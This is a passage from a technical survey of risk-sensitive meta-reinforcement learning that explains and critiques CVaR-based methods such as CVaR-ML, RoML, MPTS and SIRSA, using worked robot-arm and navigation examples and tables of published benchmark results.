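in which only the quantile $q_\alpha$ can serve as the baseline. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor derived this result in 2015. Practitioners then had to choose between giving up the critic, which makes the gradient noisy, and accepting the bias. Rajeswaran and colleagues compromised by fitting their baseline only to the worst runs, which worked well in their experiments.

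### The unbiased gradient over tasks

Now suppose that the driving problem is one of many tasks and is among the worst $\alpha$ by task value. CVaR of task values keeps all of this task's runs, including those that earned 20. The contributions then add up to 6 for any baseline, because the rates of change again sum to zero. The gradient now favours the fast route, which is correct because that route averages 16 and this objective does not count bad luck within a task as risk.

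Theorem 1 of Greenberg and colleagues states the general result. In the notation used here,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(J(\pi_\theta;c)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}\big[ (G-b) \textstyle\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t,h_t) \,\big|\, c \big] \,\Big|\, J(\pi_\theta;c) \le q_\alpha \Big],$$

where $q_\alpha$ is now the quantile of task values and $b$ can be any baseline that does not depend on $\theta$. The inner expectation is the ordinary policy gradient for one task, and the outer one averages it over the worst tasks.

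The dual form of CVaR explains the difference. CVaR of task values is the lowest expectation over beliefs that give each task probability at most $D(c)/\alpha$. The policy changes the task values but not these caps, so if a single belief attains the minimum, one can hold it fixed and differentiate only the task values. In a single MDP, the caps apply to whole runs, whose probabilities depend on the policy. The caps therefore change with the policy, which adds a term to the gradient that only the right baseline accounts for.

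The theorem assumes that returns within each task have a continuous distribution and that the task value varies continuously across tasks. These assumptions are not quite sufficient, because the proof also requires the worst set of tasks to have a total probability of exactly $\alpha$. This can fail when many tasks have the same value at the quantile. With a finite list of tasks, the set usually includes one task that should count only in part, which the dual argument handles with a partial weight. But if two tasks tie at the boundary, CVaR can have a kink there and therefore no gradient.

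### CVaR-ML discards the easier tasks

The first algorithm by Greenberg and colleagues, CVaR-ML, follows directly from the theorem. It samples $N$ tasks from $D$, runs the meta-policy $M$ times in each, and estimates each task's value by averaging its returns. It then passes the runs from the worst $\alpha N$ tasks to the training step of an existing meta-learning method and discards the rest. At $\alpha = 0.05$, it trains on one in 20 of the sampled tasks.

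Greenberg and colleagues say that the theorem guarantees unbiased gradients for CVaR-ML, but the guarantee requires exact task values, and their experiments use only one run per task ($M = 1$). With one run, selecting tasks by their average return is the same as selecting runs by their return, so the algorithm in effect optimises CVaR of the total return with a critic, the combination that gives biased gradients. It also discards lucky runs in hard tasks, from which the meta-policy could learn what works there. Using more runs per task would reduce the problem but require proportionally more simulation.

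### RoML samples more hard tasks

Robust Meta RL (RoML) trains on every task it runs but changes which tasks it samples. It uses the cross-entropy method, a technique for sampling rare events, to adjust the parameter $\phi$ of a family of task distributions $D_\phi$ that includes the original $D$. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of tasks from $D_\phi$, with an optional share from $D$ so that no task disappears from training.
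2. Run the meta-policy in each task and train on all the runs.
3. Weight each task by $D(c)/D_\phi(c)$ to correct for the altered sampling, and use the weights to estimate the return that marks off the worst $\alpha$ under $D$.
4. Refit $\phi$ to the tasks below that return. If the worst fraction $\beta$ of the batch is a larger group, use that group instead.

An idealised example shows how quickly this can work. Suppose the context is rain intensity, which is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and more rain always lowers the return. The worst 1% of tasks have intensities above 4.6. With $\beta = 0.05$, the first update uses the worst 5% of the batch, whose mean intensity is 4, so the next batch comes from an exponential distribution with that mean. More than 5% of that batch lies above 4.6, so the second update can use the 1% threshold and raises the mean to 5.6. After two updates, 44%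 of the sampled tasks belong to the worst 1% of the original distribution.

Greenberg and colleagues claim that sample efficiency improves by a factor of up to $1/\alpha$. Their Proposition 1 compares sampling tasks from $D$, which leaves a fraction $1-\alpha$ of them unused, with sampling directly from the worst $\alpha$. Direct sampling reduces the variance of the gradient estimate by a factor of at least $1/\alpha$, so with $\alpha = 0.05$ it needs at most a twentieth as many tasks for the same precision. The proposition assumes that the sampler knows exactly which tasks are in the tail. In the rain example, the share of tail tasks rises by a factor of 44 rather than 100.

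The remaining tasks also affect what RoML learns, because it gives every sampled task equal weight in training and so maximises the average over $D_\phi$. This matches CVaR only as far as $D_\phi$ matches the true tail. In the example, about 12% of the sampled tasks have an intensity above 12, which occurs less than once in 160,000 tasks under $D$. The chosen family of distributions can also prevent a good match. In most of the control experiments, each parameter's distribution can lean towards one end of its range but not both at once. If very light and very heavy robots are both hard to control, the sampler cannot concentrate on both.

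Besides being more efficient than CVaR-ML, RoML never discards a run because it went well. It uses the returns from one batch to determine which tasks appear in later batches, but it trains on every run in the current batch.

### Navigation and control results

In the navigation test, the agent must reach a target across an abyss. A short route crosses an exposed bridge, where rain makes the agent's movements erratic and causes damage, and a longer route avoids the bridge. The rain's intensity is the hidden context. The agent has four episodes of 32 steps in each task and loses up to 1/32 of a point per step until it arrives. If it falls, it can no longer reach the target and keeps losing points until the episode ends. Greenberg and colleagues trained each method for 5 million steps at $\alpha = 0.01$ and tested it on 3,000 tasks, with 30 repetitions.

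The risk-neutral method was VariBAD, which trains a recurrent network to compress the history into an approximate belief about the task. It learned to take the short route and occasionally fell. CVaR-ML and RoML both learned to take the long route, which gave them better CVaR. RoML learned much faster than CVaR-ML and had a competitive average return. Once RoML's policy avoided the bridge, the weather no longer affected its returns, and the sampler drifted back towards the original distribution.

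The other experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator, to train a running "cheetah", a humanoid and a four-legged "ant". Depending on the environment, the hidden context is a target velocity or location, a body mass, or several physical properties at once. Each task has two episodes of 200 steps, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The table shows the average return for versions of the cheetah, over all 1,000 test tasks and over the worst 5% of them.

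| Hidden context | VariBAD, worst 5% | RoML, worst 5% | CVaR-ML, worst 5% | VariBAD, all | RoML, all | CVaR-ML, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target velocity | −202 | −184 | −897 | −82 | −95 | −574 |
| Mass | 1072 | 1259 | 38 | 1558 | 1581 | 113 |
| Mass, head size, damping | 835 | 935 | 76 | 1616 | 1582 | 193 |
| Ten properties (second version) | 1536 | 1697 | 141 | 1984 | 1950 | 250 |

CVaR-ML failed to learn in every cheetah environment. Its returns were very low even on average, so excessive caution does not explain the failure. Greenberg and colleagues report that longer training did not help, and suggest that the small number of tasks left in each batch may be the cause. Another possible cause is the use of one run per task, since the theorem's protection against biased gradients does not apply in that case. An experiment with larger $M$ could help distinguish the two explanations.

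RoML achieved a higher CVaR than its risk-neutral counterpart in all 18 comparisons, 12 with VariBAD and six with PEARL, a method that infers hidden task variables from recorded experience. With VariBAD, CVaR rose by 17% for the cheetah of unknown mass but only from 1365 to 1368 for the ant with three unknown properties. The average return improved in five of the 18 comparisons, but sometimes it fell sharply while CVaR barely rose. On the cheetah with three unknown properties, for example, RoML with PEARL raised the return on the worst 5% of tasks by 8 points and lowered the average return by 218.

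The sampler has to adapt as the policy changes. Greenberg and colleagues replaced it with a simple version that stored the worst five of the first 100 tasks and kept sampling them. On the cheetah with ten unknown properties shown in the table, this version scored 1340 in the worst 5% of tasks, compared with 1536 for ordinary VariBAD and 1697 for RoML.

### Predicting which tasks are hard

RoML can favour only the regions of task space that its family of distributions can describe. In *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) instead propose training a second model to predict the difficulty of individual tasks. Their method, MPTS, draws more candidate tasks than it needs and uses a small generative network to predict the current policy's loss on each. It selects the tasks with the highest scores, which combine the predicted loss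 with the network's uncertainty about it. The agent then practises on these tasks, the only ones that need to be simulated, and the results become training data for the network.

Wang and colleagues compared MPTS with RoML on two cheetah environments, using PEARL for both methods. (They measure CVaR on losses with the opposite convention, so their level 0.95 is $\alpha = 0.05$ here.) They report that MPTS substantially outperformed RoML in the worst 5% of tasks. For the cheetah of unknown mass, MPTS also had an average return about 10% higher than RoML's. RoML with PEARL fell short of ordinary PEARL by roughly the same amount in the experiments by Greenberg and colleagues, so MPTS appears to have avoided RoML's lower average return.

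The predicted losses are only moderately accurate. In a simple regression problem, the correlation between predicted and actual losses ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 and declined during training. In a simulated lunar landing with unknown engine strength, the correlation rose above 0.6 and then settled near 0.3. More selective sampling did not always help. In the regression problem, drawing eight times as many candidates as needed gave worse results than drawing a moderate number, probably because training then concentrated on too few kinds of task.

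Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, identify a source of error in the predictor. It learns from losses under the current policy, but the selected tasks are for the next policy, after another update. If $\hat\ell_t$ is the predicted loss and $\ell_{t+1}$ the loss after the update, they bound the average error by

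$$\mathbb{E}_c\big|\hat\ell_t(c) - \ell_{t+1}(c)\big| \le \sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{fit}}} + L\eta G .$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{fit}}$ accounts for the limits of the predictor and its data, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ bounds the size of the gradients, and $L$ bounds how fast the loss can change with the policy's parameters. More data can reduce the first term but not the second. The first term relies on the assumption that the predictor's data are a random sample of tasks, but MPTS selects hard ones, so the bound does not strictly apply to it.

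The remedy is to train the predictor on pairs of consecutive batches, so that it learns to predict the losses in one from the results of the other. Training reuses the last three pairs and gives older ones less weight. A second bound replaces the lag term with one proportional to $\eta^2$, plus the predictor's error in estimating how the losses are changing. The theory doesn't guarantee that this error is small, so support for the method has to come from experiments. The table shows the average return in the worst 10% of tasks (CVaR$_{0.9}$ in the paper, $\alpha = 0.1$ here), averaged over ten runs.

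| Environment | Ordinary training | Evaluating candidates and discarding the easier ones | MPTS | MPTS with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, unknown target velocity | −209.9 | −195.5 | −184.0 | −180.2 |
| Walker, unknown target velocity | −34.2 | −26.0 | −27.9 | −1.5 |
| Reaching arm, unknown target position | −31.1 | −26.5 | −33.2 | −27.8 |
| Lunar landing | 185.5 | 96.8 | 251.8 | 265.8 |
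| Ergo-Reacher (another robot arm) | 70.1 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 78.3 |

The look-ahead version beat the original MPTS in every row, most clearly on the walker, though several of the other differences are within the margin of error. The new runs also weaken Wang and colleagues' claim that MPTS beat ordinary training by more than 20% in the worst 10% of tasks on all their meta-learning benchmarks. In these runs, MPTS's advantage on the cheetah was about 12%, and on the reaching arm it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The lunar landing results show that discarding easier tasks can backfire, as it did with CVaR-ML. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to frequently sampling tasks the agent cannot solve.

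The comparison also uses different values of $\alpha$ for training and evaluation. For the meta-learning environments, Wen and colleagues draw 1.5 candidates for each task they select, so they train on roughly the worst two thirds ($\alpha \approx 0.67$). The results at $\alpha = 0.1$ show how well this mild preference for hard tasks carries over to the worst 10% of tasks.

### Choosing prompts for language models

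Researchers also use this kind of sampling to train language models. Wen and colleagues applied their predictor to Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Each prompt counts as a task. However, the sampler favors prompts that the model solves about half the time and avoids the hardest ones.

The reason is that the training algorithm generates eight responses to each prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards. If the model solves a prompt 1% of the time, all eight responses are wrong 92% of the time, and the model then learns nothing about which solutions work. At a success rate of 50%, all eight have the same result less than 1% of the time. Predictive sampling raised accuracy on the harder version of the puzzle from 51.1% with uniform sampling to 55.7%, and on the standard version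 from 73.8% to 75.1%. The method improves average accuracy and learning speed. It uses the predictor from robust training but does not optimise CVaR, so it offers no protection on the worst prompts.

### A promise about the training distribution

RoML's objective covers only tasks drawn from $D$. If $D$ is right and the optimisation succeeds, the meta-policy does well on average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of tasks and has the same protection against altered task frequencies as any policy that maximises CVaR of task values. It has no protection against tasks outside $D$. Wang and colleagues trained lunar landers with engine strengths from 4 to 20, then tested them at strengths from 1 to 4 and from 20 to 23. All the methods struggled with the hard tasks outside the training range, although MPTS did best.

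Training on hard tasks influences how the agent interprets evidence during an episode. Suppose one robot arm in five is weak under $D$, and RoML raises this to three in five. As in the earlier example, strong arms answer a command with a long movement 90% of the time and weak arms 20% of the time. After one long movement, the probability that the arm is weak is 5% under $D$ but 25% under the altered distribution. A meta-policy trained on the altered distribution will tend to act on the higher figure, so it needs more evidence before it stops acting cautiously.

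But this adjustment happens once, before the episode, and assumes that the simulator's likelihoods are right. If they are wrong, more data can still make the agent more confident in the wrong task, as with the weak arm that made long movements 60% of the time. RoML's objective does not protect against such an error in the current belief. RAMCP can at least plan for CVaR over whatever belief the agent holds at deployment, whereas RoML fixes both the distribution and the level of caution during training.

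In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) train a population of meta-policies, each robust to a different amount of shift between the training and test tasks. At test time, their framework selects the meta-policy whose robustness best suits the tasks it encounters, and that meta-policy then adapts to each task as usual.

The three policies from the small worked decision can serve as such a population. If the context frequencies remain at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), policy A is best. If they shift to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), A averages 3.4, B 5.5 and C 4, so the agent should switch to B. A single policy trained for one level of $\alpha$ would be too cautious in one case or not cautious enough in the other. To choose well, the agent needs enough experience to tell which policy yields more reward, and a rare but disastrous context may not appear while it is comparing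 them. Choosing among the policies corrects for how common each kind of task is, but it does not help an agent that has misidentified its current task.

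## SIRSA, a set of contexts centred on an estimate

RoML fixes its level of caution during training, but an agent that has just measured its gain and has no information about its peg should be more cautious about the peg than about the gain. Xie, Sodhani and colleagues designed System Identification and Risk-Sensitive Adaptation (SIRSA) for this situation. The algorithm keeps an uncertainty set around its current estimate of the context, updates the set after every step, and gives it to the policy as an input. For the peg-holding arm, the set should soon narrow to almost a single gain while still covering a range of peg sizes.

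### One policy for many sets

A robust contextual MDP is a contextual MDP with an initial uncertainty set $\Xi$, which the agent receives at the start of the episode. In SIRSA a centre $\mu$ and a width $\sigma$ describe the set, with one entry in each for every hidden parameter. The strict objective would be the lowest task value in $\Xi$. Xie and colleagues use a softer one, which treats all contexts in the set as equally likely and takes the CVaR:

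$$J_\alpha(\pi;\Xi) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(J(\pi;c)\big), \qquad c \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(\Xi) .$$

The SIRSA paper's definition does not make clear whether the outcomes are returns or task values, but the algorithm ranks contexts by expected return, which averages out randomness within each task.

Most robust training fixes one set in advance, and a new set then requires a new policy. In the multi-set problem, a single policy $\pi(a \mid s, \Xi)$ has to cope with sets it never met in training. It maximises

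$$\mathbb{E}_{\Xi \sim p(\Xi)}\big[ J_\alpha(\pi;\Xi) \big] ,$$

where $p(\Xi)$ is a distribution over sets. Since the policy can see which set it has, doing well on one set need not cost it anything on another, though a network of limited size may still neglect rare sets.

When Xie and colleagues discuss contexts that the agent cannot tell apart, they propose a different objective, which is to minimise the largest regret. Regret is the gap between the policy's return and the best return possible in the true context. Suppose that the near box yields 30 points for a thin peg and none for a thick one, and that the far box always yields 12. Going near risks a regret of 12 and going far a regret of 18, so minimising the largest regret favours the near box. The worst-case return is 0 for the near box and 12 for the far box, so maximising it favours the far box. SIRSA optimises returns, not regret,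 so it also favours the far box.

### From predictions to a set

The starting point is a method called UP-OSI, which, as *BAPR* (2026) describes it, predicts the dynamics parameters from recent states and actions and passes them to a universal policy. SIRSA replaces the single prediction with an ensemble of $B$ neural networks. Each network $f_i$ takes the current set and the recent history $h$ and predicts the context. Training minimises the squared error between the prediction and the true context, which the simulator knows. The mean and standard deviation of the predictions then define the new set:

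$$\mu' = \mathrm{mean}\big\{f_i(\mu,\sigma,h)\big\}, \qquad \sigma' = \mathrm{std}\big\{f_i(\mu,\sigma,h)\big\} .$$

At the next step, $(\mu',\sigma')$ replaces $(\mu,\sigma)$. According to the paper's appendix, the networks receive only one transition at a time, so they get what the agent learned earlier only through the centre and the width.

The shape of the set is slightly unclear. Xie and colleagues call it an $\ell_1$-ball, which would limit the sum of the deviations across parameters. But when they test wrong initial sets, they treat $\sigma$ as a separate width for each parameter, which describes a box. The example below uses a box.

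The policy learns with the help of a critic $Q(s,a,c)$, which predicts the value of action $a$ in state $s$ when the context is $c$. For a given state, SIRSA draws $N$ contexts uniformly from the set, asks the critic for a value in each, and sorts them from worst to best. It then adjusts the policy to raise the average over the worst ones,

$$\frac{1}{\lfloor \alpha N \rfloor} \sum_{i=1}^{\lfloor \alpha N \rfloor} Q\big(s,a,\tilde c_{[i]}\big) ,$$

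where $\tilde c_{[i]}$ is the context with the $i$-th lowest value. Unlike EPOpt, SIRSA needs no extra runs to compare contexts, and its critic learns from all the experience it has. The gradient also passes through the critic's values and not through the probabilities of whole runs, so the baseline that can reverse a CVaR policy gradient plays no part. In exchange, everything depends on the critic being right about contexts in which the agent may never have visited the state in question.

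### One update for the peg-holding arm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the initial set covers gains from 0.8 to 1.4 and peg sizes from 14 to 20 mm, and that the small hole takes pegs up to 17.5 mm. The arm makes one movement, and five networks predict the context:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.22 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
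| Peg size (mm) | 15 | 19 | 17 | 15 | 19 | 17 | 2 |

The new set covers gains from 1.18 to 1.22 and sizes from 15 to 19 mm, so after one movement the gain is nearly known but the size is still very uncertain.

SIRSA now draws ten contexts from this set. Their gains are nearly identical, so only the sizes matter. The far box is worth 20 points for any peg. For the near box, the critic's values fall gradually from 30 to 0, because a network tends to smooth over a sharp jump:

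| Peg size (mm) | 15.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 | 16.3 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.9 | 18.3 | 18.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of going near | 30 | 30 | 30 | 29 | 28 | 26 | 20 | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Over all ten contexts the near box averages 20.4, so at $\alpha = 1$ the update slightly favours it. At $\alpha = 0.5$ only the five thickest pegs count, the near box averages 11.4, and the update favours the far box. The boxes are close enough here that leaving out only the best context would also make the update favour the far box, since the other nine average 19.3. The actual action is a small movement of the joints, and each update changes the policy only slightly in the better direction.

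### Training and testing

SIRSA builds on Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience and rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. Training starts with the ordinary objective and switches to CVaR later, much as EPOpt trains on all its runs at first. Xie and colleagues used four networks in the ensemble and 50 sampled contexts per update. They used 80 training sets of ten contexts each in all but the simplest environment. For peg insertion, each stage lasts 150,000 iterations. Because the arm gets no reward until the peg is in a box, they first trained an agent for 300,000 steps with a denser reward and reused its experience.

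They tested on 20 new sets, each centred on a context that was not in training. From each set they drew 50 contexts uniformly, ran the policy in each, and recorded the lowest and the average return. They repeated this for ten policies per method, trained from different random seeds. The lowest of 50 returns lies at about the worst 2% of outcomes, which is more extreme than any $\alpha$ they trained with. The lowest return also reflects bad luck within a run, which SIRSA's objective averages out.

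A preliminary test used an agent that steers round an obstacle, with either the obstacle's size or the agent's own speed unknown. The agent can learn its speed from one step, but it can learn the obstacle's size only by touching it. The test compared System ID, which is SIRSA without the CVaR objective, with Set-EPOpt, a version of EPOpt that takes the initial set as an input and never updates it. Set-EPOpt had the better sampled minimum when the size was unknown (39.4 against 37.7), and System ID had the better one when the speed was unknown (37.9 against 37.3). Both differences are small but in the expected direction.

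In the main comparison, both parameters of the obstacle task were unknown. Minitaur is a four-legged robot with unknown masses and one leg that ignores some commands. The half-cheetah has an unknown mass, unknown joint friction and one unreliable joint. The table shows the average sampled minimum with its standard error.

| Method | Obstacle | Minitaur | Half-cheetah | Peg insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
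| Policy ensemble | 36.8 ± 0.3 | 178.0 ± 7.1 | 3988 ± 75 | 45.2 ± 3.0 |
| System ID | 37.6 ± 0.3 | 174.0 ± 10.8 | 3774 ± 318 | 73.7 ± 4.3 |
| EPOpt | 36.3 ± 0.6 | 172.2 ± 7.3 | 2272 ± 218 | 43.2 ± 5.4 |
| Set-EPOpt | 37.1 ± 0.5 | 183.1 ± 7.5 | 3806 ± 224 | 70.6 ± 3.6 |
| WCPG | 34.8 ± 0.6 | 165.5 ± 17.7 | 3747 ± 229 | 33.8 ± 7.2 |
| Set-WCPG | 34.7 ± 0.7 | 174.5 ± 10.0 | 3871 ± 207 | 68.3 ± 4.6 |
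| SIRSA | 37.9 ± 0.2 | 187.8 ± 7.6 | 4146 ± 112 | 83.4 ± 4.5 |
| Policy given the true context | 38.6 ± 0.3 | 172.2 ± 4.1 | 4246 ± 59 | 78.2 ± 3.6 |

The policy ensemble draws five contexts from the initial set and mixes their policies. WCPG (Worst Cases Policy Gradients) assumes that returns follow a normal distribution and computes CVaR from an estimated mean and variance. This baseline may have been weaker than it should have been. For a normal distribution, CVaR lies below the mean by a multiple of the standard deviation that falls from 1.27 at $\alpha = 0.25$ to 0 at $\alpha = 1$. The formula in the appendix gives 0.65 and 0.29 at the same values of $\alpha$, so if the code followed it, changing $\alpha$ affected WCPG's caution much less than intended. Consistent with this, WCPG's scores barely vary with $\alpha$ in three of the four environments.

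Peg insertion is the clearest success. SIRSA's sampled minimum is 13% above System ID's, and its average return is higher too, at 109.5 against 101.3. One trial with a thick peg illustrates why. The Set-EPOpt arm had not worked out its gain and reached neither box. The System ID arm had, but it tried to force the peg into the small hole, while the SIRSA arm went to the far box. (The returns cannot be in the units of the published reward, which is at most one point per step for 50 steps, so only the comparison between methods means anything.)

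Giving the policy the current context set as an input made a large difference by itself. On peg insertion, it raised EPOpt from 43.2 to 70.6 and WCPG from 33.8 to 68.3. Without this input, both methods have to be robust to the whole range of contexts seen in training.

On Minitaur, most of the methods score within noise of each other, and Xie and colleagues suggest that knowing the context is less critical there. The policy given the true context scored below SIRSA both on Minitaur, at 172.2, and on peg insertion. Such a policy could in principle match any other in every context, so imperfect training and chance affect these scores enough to put it behind SIRSA. SIRSA leads System ID on peg insertion by 9.7 points, about one and a half times the standard error of the difference. On the half-cheetah, it leads the policy ensemble by 158, about 1.2 times the standard error.

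### How much of the gain comes from caution

For each method that uses $\alpha$, the comparison shows the best of four levels, chosen by performance on the test sets themselves. If four independent versions were equally good, the best of them would score about one standard error above their average by luck alone. System ID and the policy ensemble had only one attempt each. The full results of Xie and colleagues make it possible to look at every level:

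| | Obstacle | Minitaur | Half-cheetah | Peg insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRSA, α = 0.25 | 37.9 | 169.1 | 3742 | 81.1 |
| SIRSA, α = 0.5 | 37.9 | 167.1 | 4126 | 83.4 |
| SIRSA, α = 0.75 | 37.5 | 149.6 | 3583 | 76.2 |
| SIRSA, α = 1 | 37.4 | 187.8 | 4146 | 73.5 |
| System ID | 37.6 | 174.0 | 3774 | 73.7 |

SIRSA's winning scores on Minitaur and the half-cheetah come from $\alpha = 1$, where the objective is the average over the set, with no aversion to bad contexts. On Minitaur, every cautious version did worse than System ID. The half-cheetah results go up and down with no pattern as $\alpha$ changes, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of $\alpha$.

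Peg insertion is the only environment where caution clearly seems to help. At $\alpha = 1$, SIRSA scores almost exactly the same as System ID, and all three cautious versions score higher, with the best result at $\alpha = 0.5$. This benefit is expected, because this is the environment in which the right action depends on a parameter that the agent cannot identify.

With the other methods, caution often failed to improve even the worst results. Across five methods and four environments, training for the average gave the best sampled minimum in 13 of 20 cases. EPOpt at $\alpha = 0.25$ never inserted the peg, and Set-EPOpt's result on Minitaur fell from 183.1 at $\alpha = 1$ to 99.3 at $\alpha = 0.25$. Xie and colleagues attribute such failures to excessive conservatism. For EPOpt, another plausible cause is a shortage of useful experience, since it trains on the worst runs.

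### What the width of the set measures

SIRSA does not guarantee that its set contains the true context, as any worst-case bound would require. Even if the prediction errors were normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, an interval of $\sigma$ on either side of the estimate would contain the true value only 68% of the time. If the errors were also independent, a box over the arm's two parameters would contain the true context 47% of the time, and a box over the half-cheetah's eight parameters (a mass, a friction and six joint failure rates) would contain it about 5% of the time.

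The squared error causes a deeper problem, because the prediction that minimises it is the average context given the evidence. Suppose the initial set is centred on a 17 mm peg and the true sizes in training lie evenly around that centre. After an uninformative movement, the best prediction is 17 mm. Five perfectly trained networks would all predict it, so the width would be zero even though the agent has learned nothing about the peg. The spread measures how much the trained networks differ from one another, which may be very little in familiar situations.

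A later method relies on this property. In *GRAM*, Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024) train a four-legged robot using a network that produces many estimates from the same history and is also trained by minimising a squared error. They expect the variance of these estimates to be small on histories like those seen in training and larger when the dynamics are new. A large variance shifts the policy towards behaviour it learned while an adversary pushed the robot. In SIRSA, however, the peg size is unknown in every training episode, so this uncertainty is familiar, and the set could in principle be narrowest where the agent most needs caution.

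The peg results suggest that the width did not collapse completely, since $\alpha$ has no effect on a set that contains a single context. Xie and colleagues do not report how wide the sets were or how often they contained the true context. They found that 8 or 16 networks did no better than 4 on peg insertion. A standard deviation estimated from four values is typically off by about 40%, so the policy does not seem to depend on a precise width.

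On ordinary regression problems, ensembles have both underestimated and overestimated uncertainty. In *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (2020), ensembles were not among the four methods that kept 95% coverage on average across nine datasets, and their coverage varied greatly between datasets. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) found that the confidence intervals of standard deep ensembles tended to be too narrow. However, *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (2023) found ensembles whose standard deviations were too large on an engineering problem, and corrected them by multiplying by a factor below one. SIRSA could also use a correction factor, and some statistical methods choose the size of a set so that its coverage has a proven level.

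### Wrong initial sets and changing contexts

Despite this lack of a guarantee, SIRSA showed some encouraging behaviour when the true context lay outside the initial set. Xie and colleagues tested this by placing every true parameter at a distance of $(1+r)\sigma$ from the set's centre, with $r$ from 0.25 to 1, so that at the largest setting the truth was twice as far from the centre as the edge was. Returns fell for all the methods, but more gradually for SIRSA and System ID than for Set-EPOpt, Set-WCPG and the policy ensemble, which keep using the initial set. SIRSA and System ID share the same identification model, so their advantage probably came from finding the right context, with caution adding little.

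This result is an average, and it depends on which parameter is estimated wrongly. The arm can correct for a wrong estimate of the gain in time, but not for a wrong estimate of the peg size. If the set contains only thin pegs, optimizing CVaR selects the near box at every level of $\alpha$.

In another test, the half-cheetah's context changed every 50 steps, with each new one drawn from the initial set. Over the 500 steps, SIRSA earned 4913, the policy ensemble 4698, Set-EPOpt 4336 and System ID 4277. Xie and colleagues conclude that caution suited to a given set is a reasonable way to handle changing conditions. However, the best SIRSA policy for the ordinary half-cheetah had $\alpha = 1$, so it is not clear that caution explains the lead. The policy ensemble came second because it never updates its estimate. The initial set stays correct throughout this test, while any estimate of the current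 context soon goes out of date.

They also started the half-cheetah with the widest possible set, which covers the full range of every parameter. SIRSA earned 4281, compared with 3619 for the policy ensemble and 3608 for System ID. EPOpt, which is trained for exactly this set, earned 1516.

### Inside the set

Even when the set contains the true context, SIRSA replaces the predictions with a uniform distribution, which can distort them. If four networks predict a 16 mm peg and one predicts 21 mm, the mean is 17 and the standard deviation about 2.2, so the set runs from roughly 14.8 to 19.2 mm. It leaves out the 21 mm prediction and gives a 19 mm peg, which no network predicted, the same weight as a 16 mm one. If the hole takes pegs up to 17.5 mm, 80% of the predictions fit but only 61% of the set does. In the simple version, where the near box gives 30 points or none, it is worth 24 on average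 under the predictions and 18.4 under the set. The far box is worth 20, so SIRSA chooses it even at $\alpha = 1$.

SIRSA can also make the opposite error, because CVaR does not bound the value in the worst context. The CVaR of task values is a lower bound in any context whose probability is at least $\alpha$, but in a continuous set each single context has probability zero. The only guarantee is then that the policy falls short of its CVaR in less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the set. If only one peg in 20 is too thick, the near box has a CVaR of 27 at $\alpha = 0.5$, so SIRSA chooses the near box. An arm with a thick peg then earns nothing, even though the set included its peg.

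There is a further gap between the objective and the algorithm. The objective ranks contexts once, by the value of the whole episode, but each update ranks them again for the state at hand. Suppose that two contexts are equally likely, nothing the agent observes distinguishes them, and it makes two choices:

| | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice, risky option | 10 | 0 |
| Second choice, risky option | 0 | 10 |
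| Safe option, either time | 4 | 4 |

Taking both risks earns 10 in either context, and playing safe twice earns 8. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the worst half of the set is one context. At the second choice, the worst context for the risky option is context 1, where it earns nothing, so the agent plays safe. Expecting to play safe later, the agent also plays safe at the first choice, where the worst context for the risky option is context 2. It earns 8 when taking both risks would have guaranteed 10. A rectangular adversary can also change the context between steps, and so combine the worst moments of different contexts. The problem is milder in SIRSA because its critic keeps the context fixed for the rest of the episode and the pessimism does not build up from step to step.

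*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) proves a related result for agents that learn the whole distribution of returns. If such an agent chooses the action with the best CVaR in each state, it can converge to a policy that optimises neither the CVaR of the total return nor the CVaR applied at every step.

### True contexts and the value of looking

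The ensemble and the critic need the true context of every training task. A simulator can supply it, but records of real patients or machines usually cannot. At deployment the agent no longer needs the true context, but someone still has to provide the initial set of contexts.

SIRSA also does not specifically encourage the agent to seek information. Its critic takes the state, the action and the true context as inputs, but not the uncertainty set, so it cannot assign an action extra value for narrowing the set and improving later choices, as the first pull does in RAMCP's bandit. Xie and colleagues leave deliberate exploration as an open question. Their experiments could hardly have shown its value because, by their account, the agent could either learn the parameters in one step or not learn them at all. A harder test would require a robot to shake a container several times to find out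 how full it is.

They suggest that the agent could do without the true contexts by learning its own representation of the task from unlabelled experience. But the centre and width of the set would then be defined in a learned space, so an engineer who knows that the pegs measure between 14 and 20 mm would have no direct way to give the agent that range.

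## GDR-MDP, the worst belief near the inferred one

SIRSA's box does not record how many of its networks predicted each context. In the earlier example, four of the five predicted a thin peg. If an agent takes this as a belief of 0.8 that the peg is thin, the near box is worth 24 points on average and the far box 20. The agent can keep this belief and allow for error in it. If the true probability could be up to 0.1 lower, the near box is still worth at least 21 points. If it could be up to 0.2 lower, the near box might be worth only 18, so a robust agent goes to the far box.

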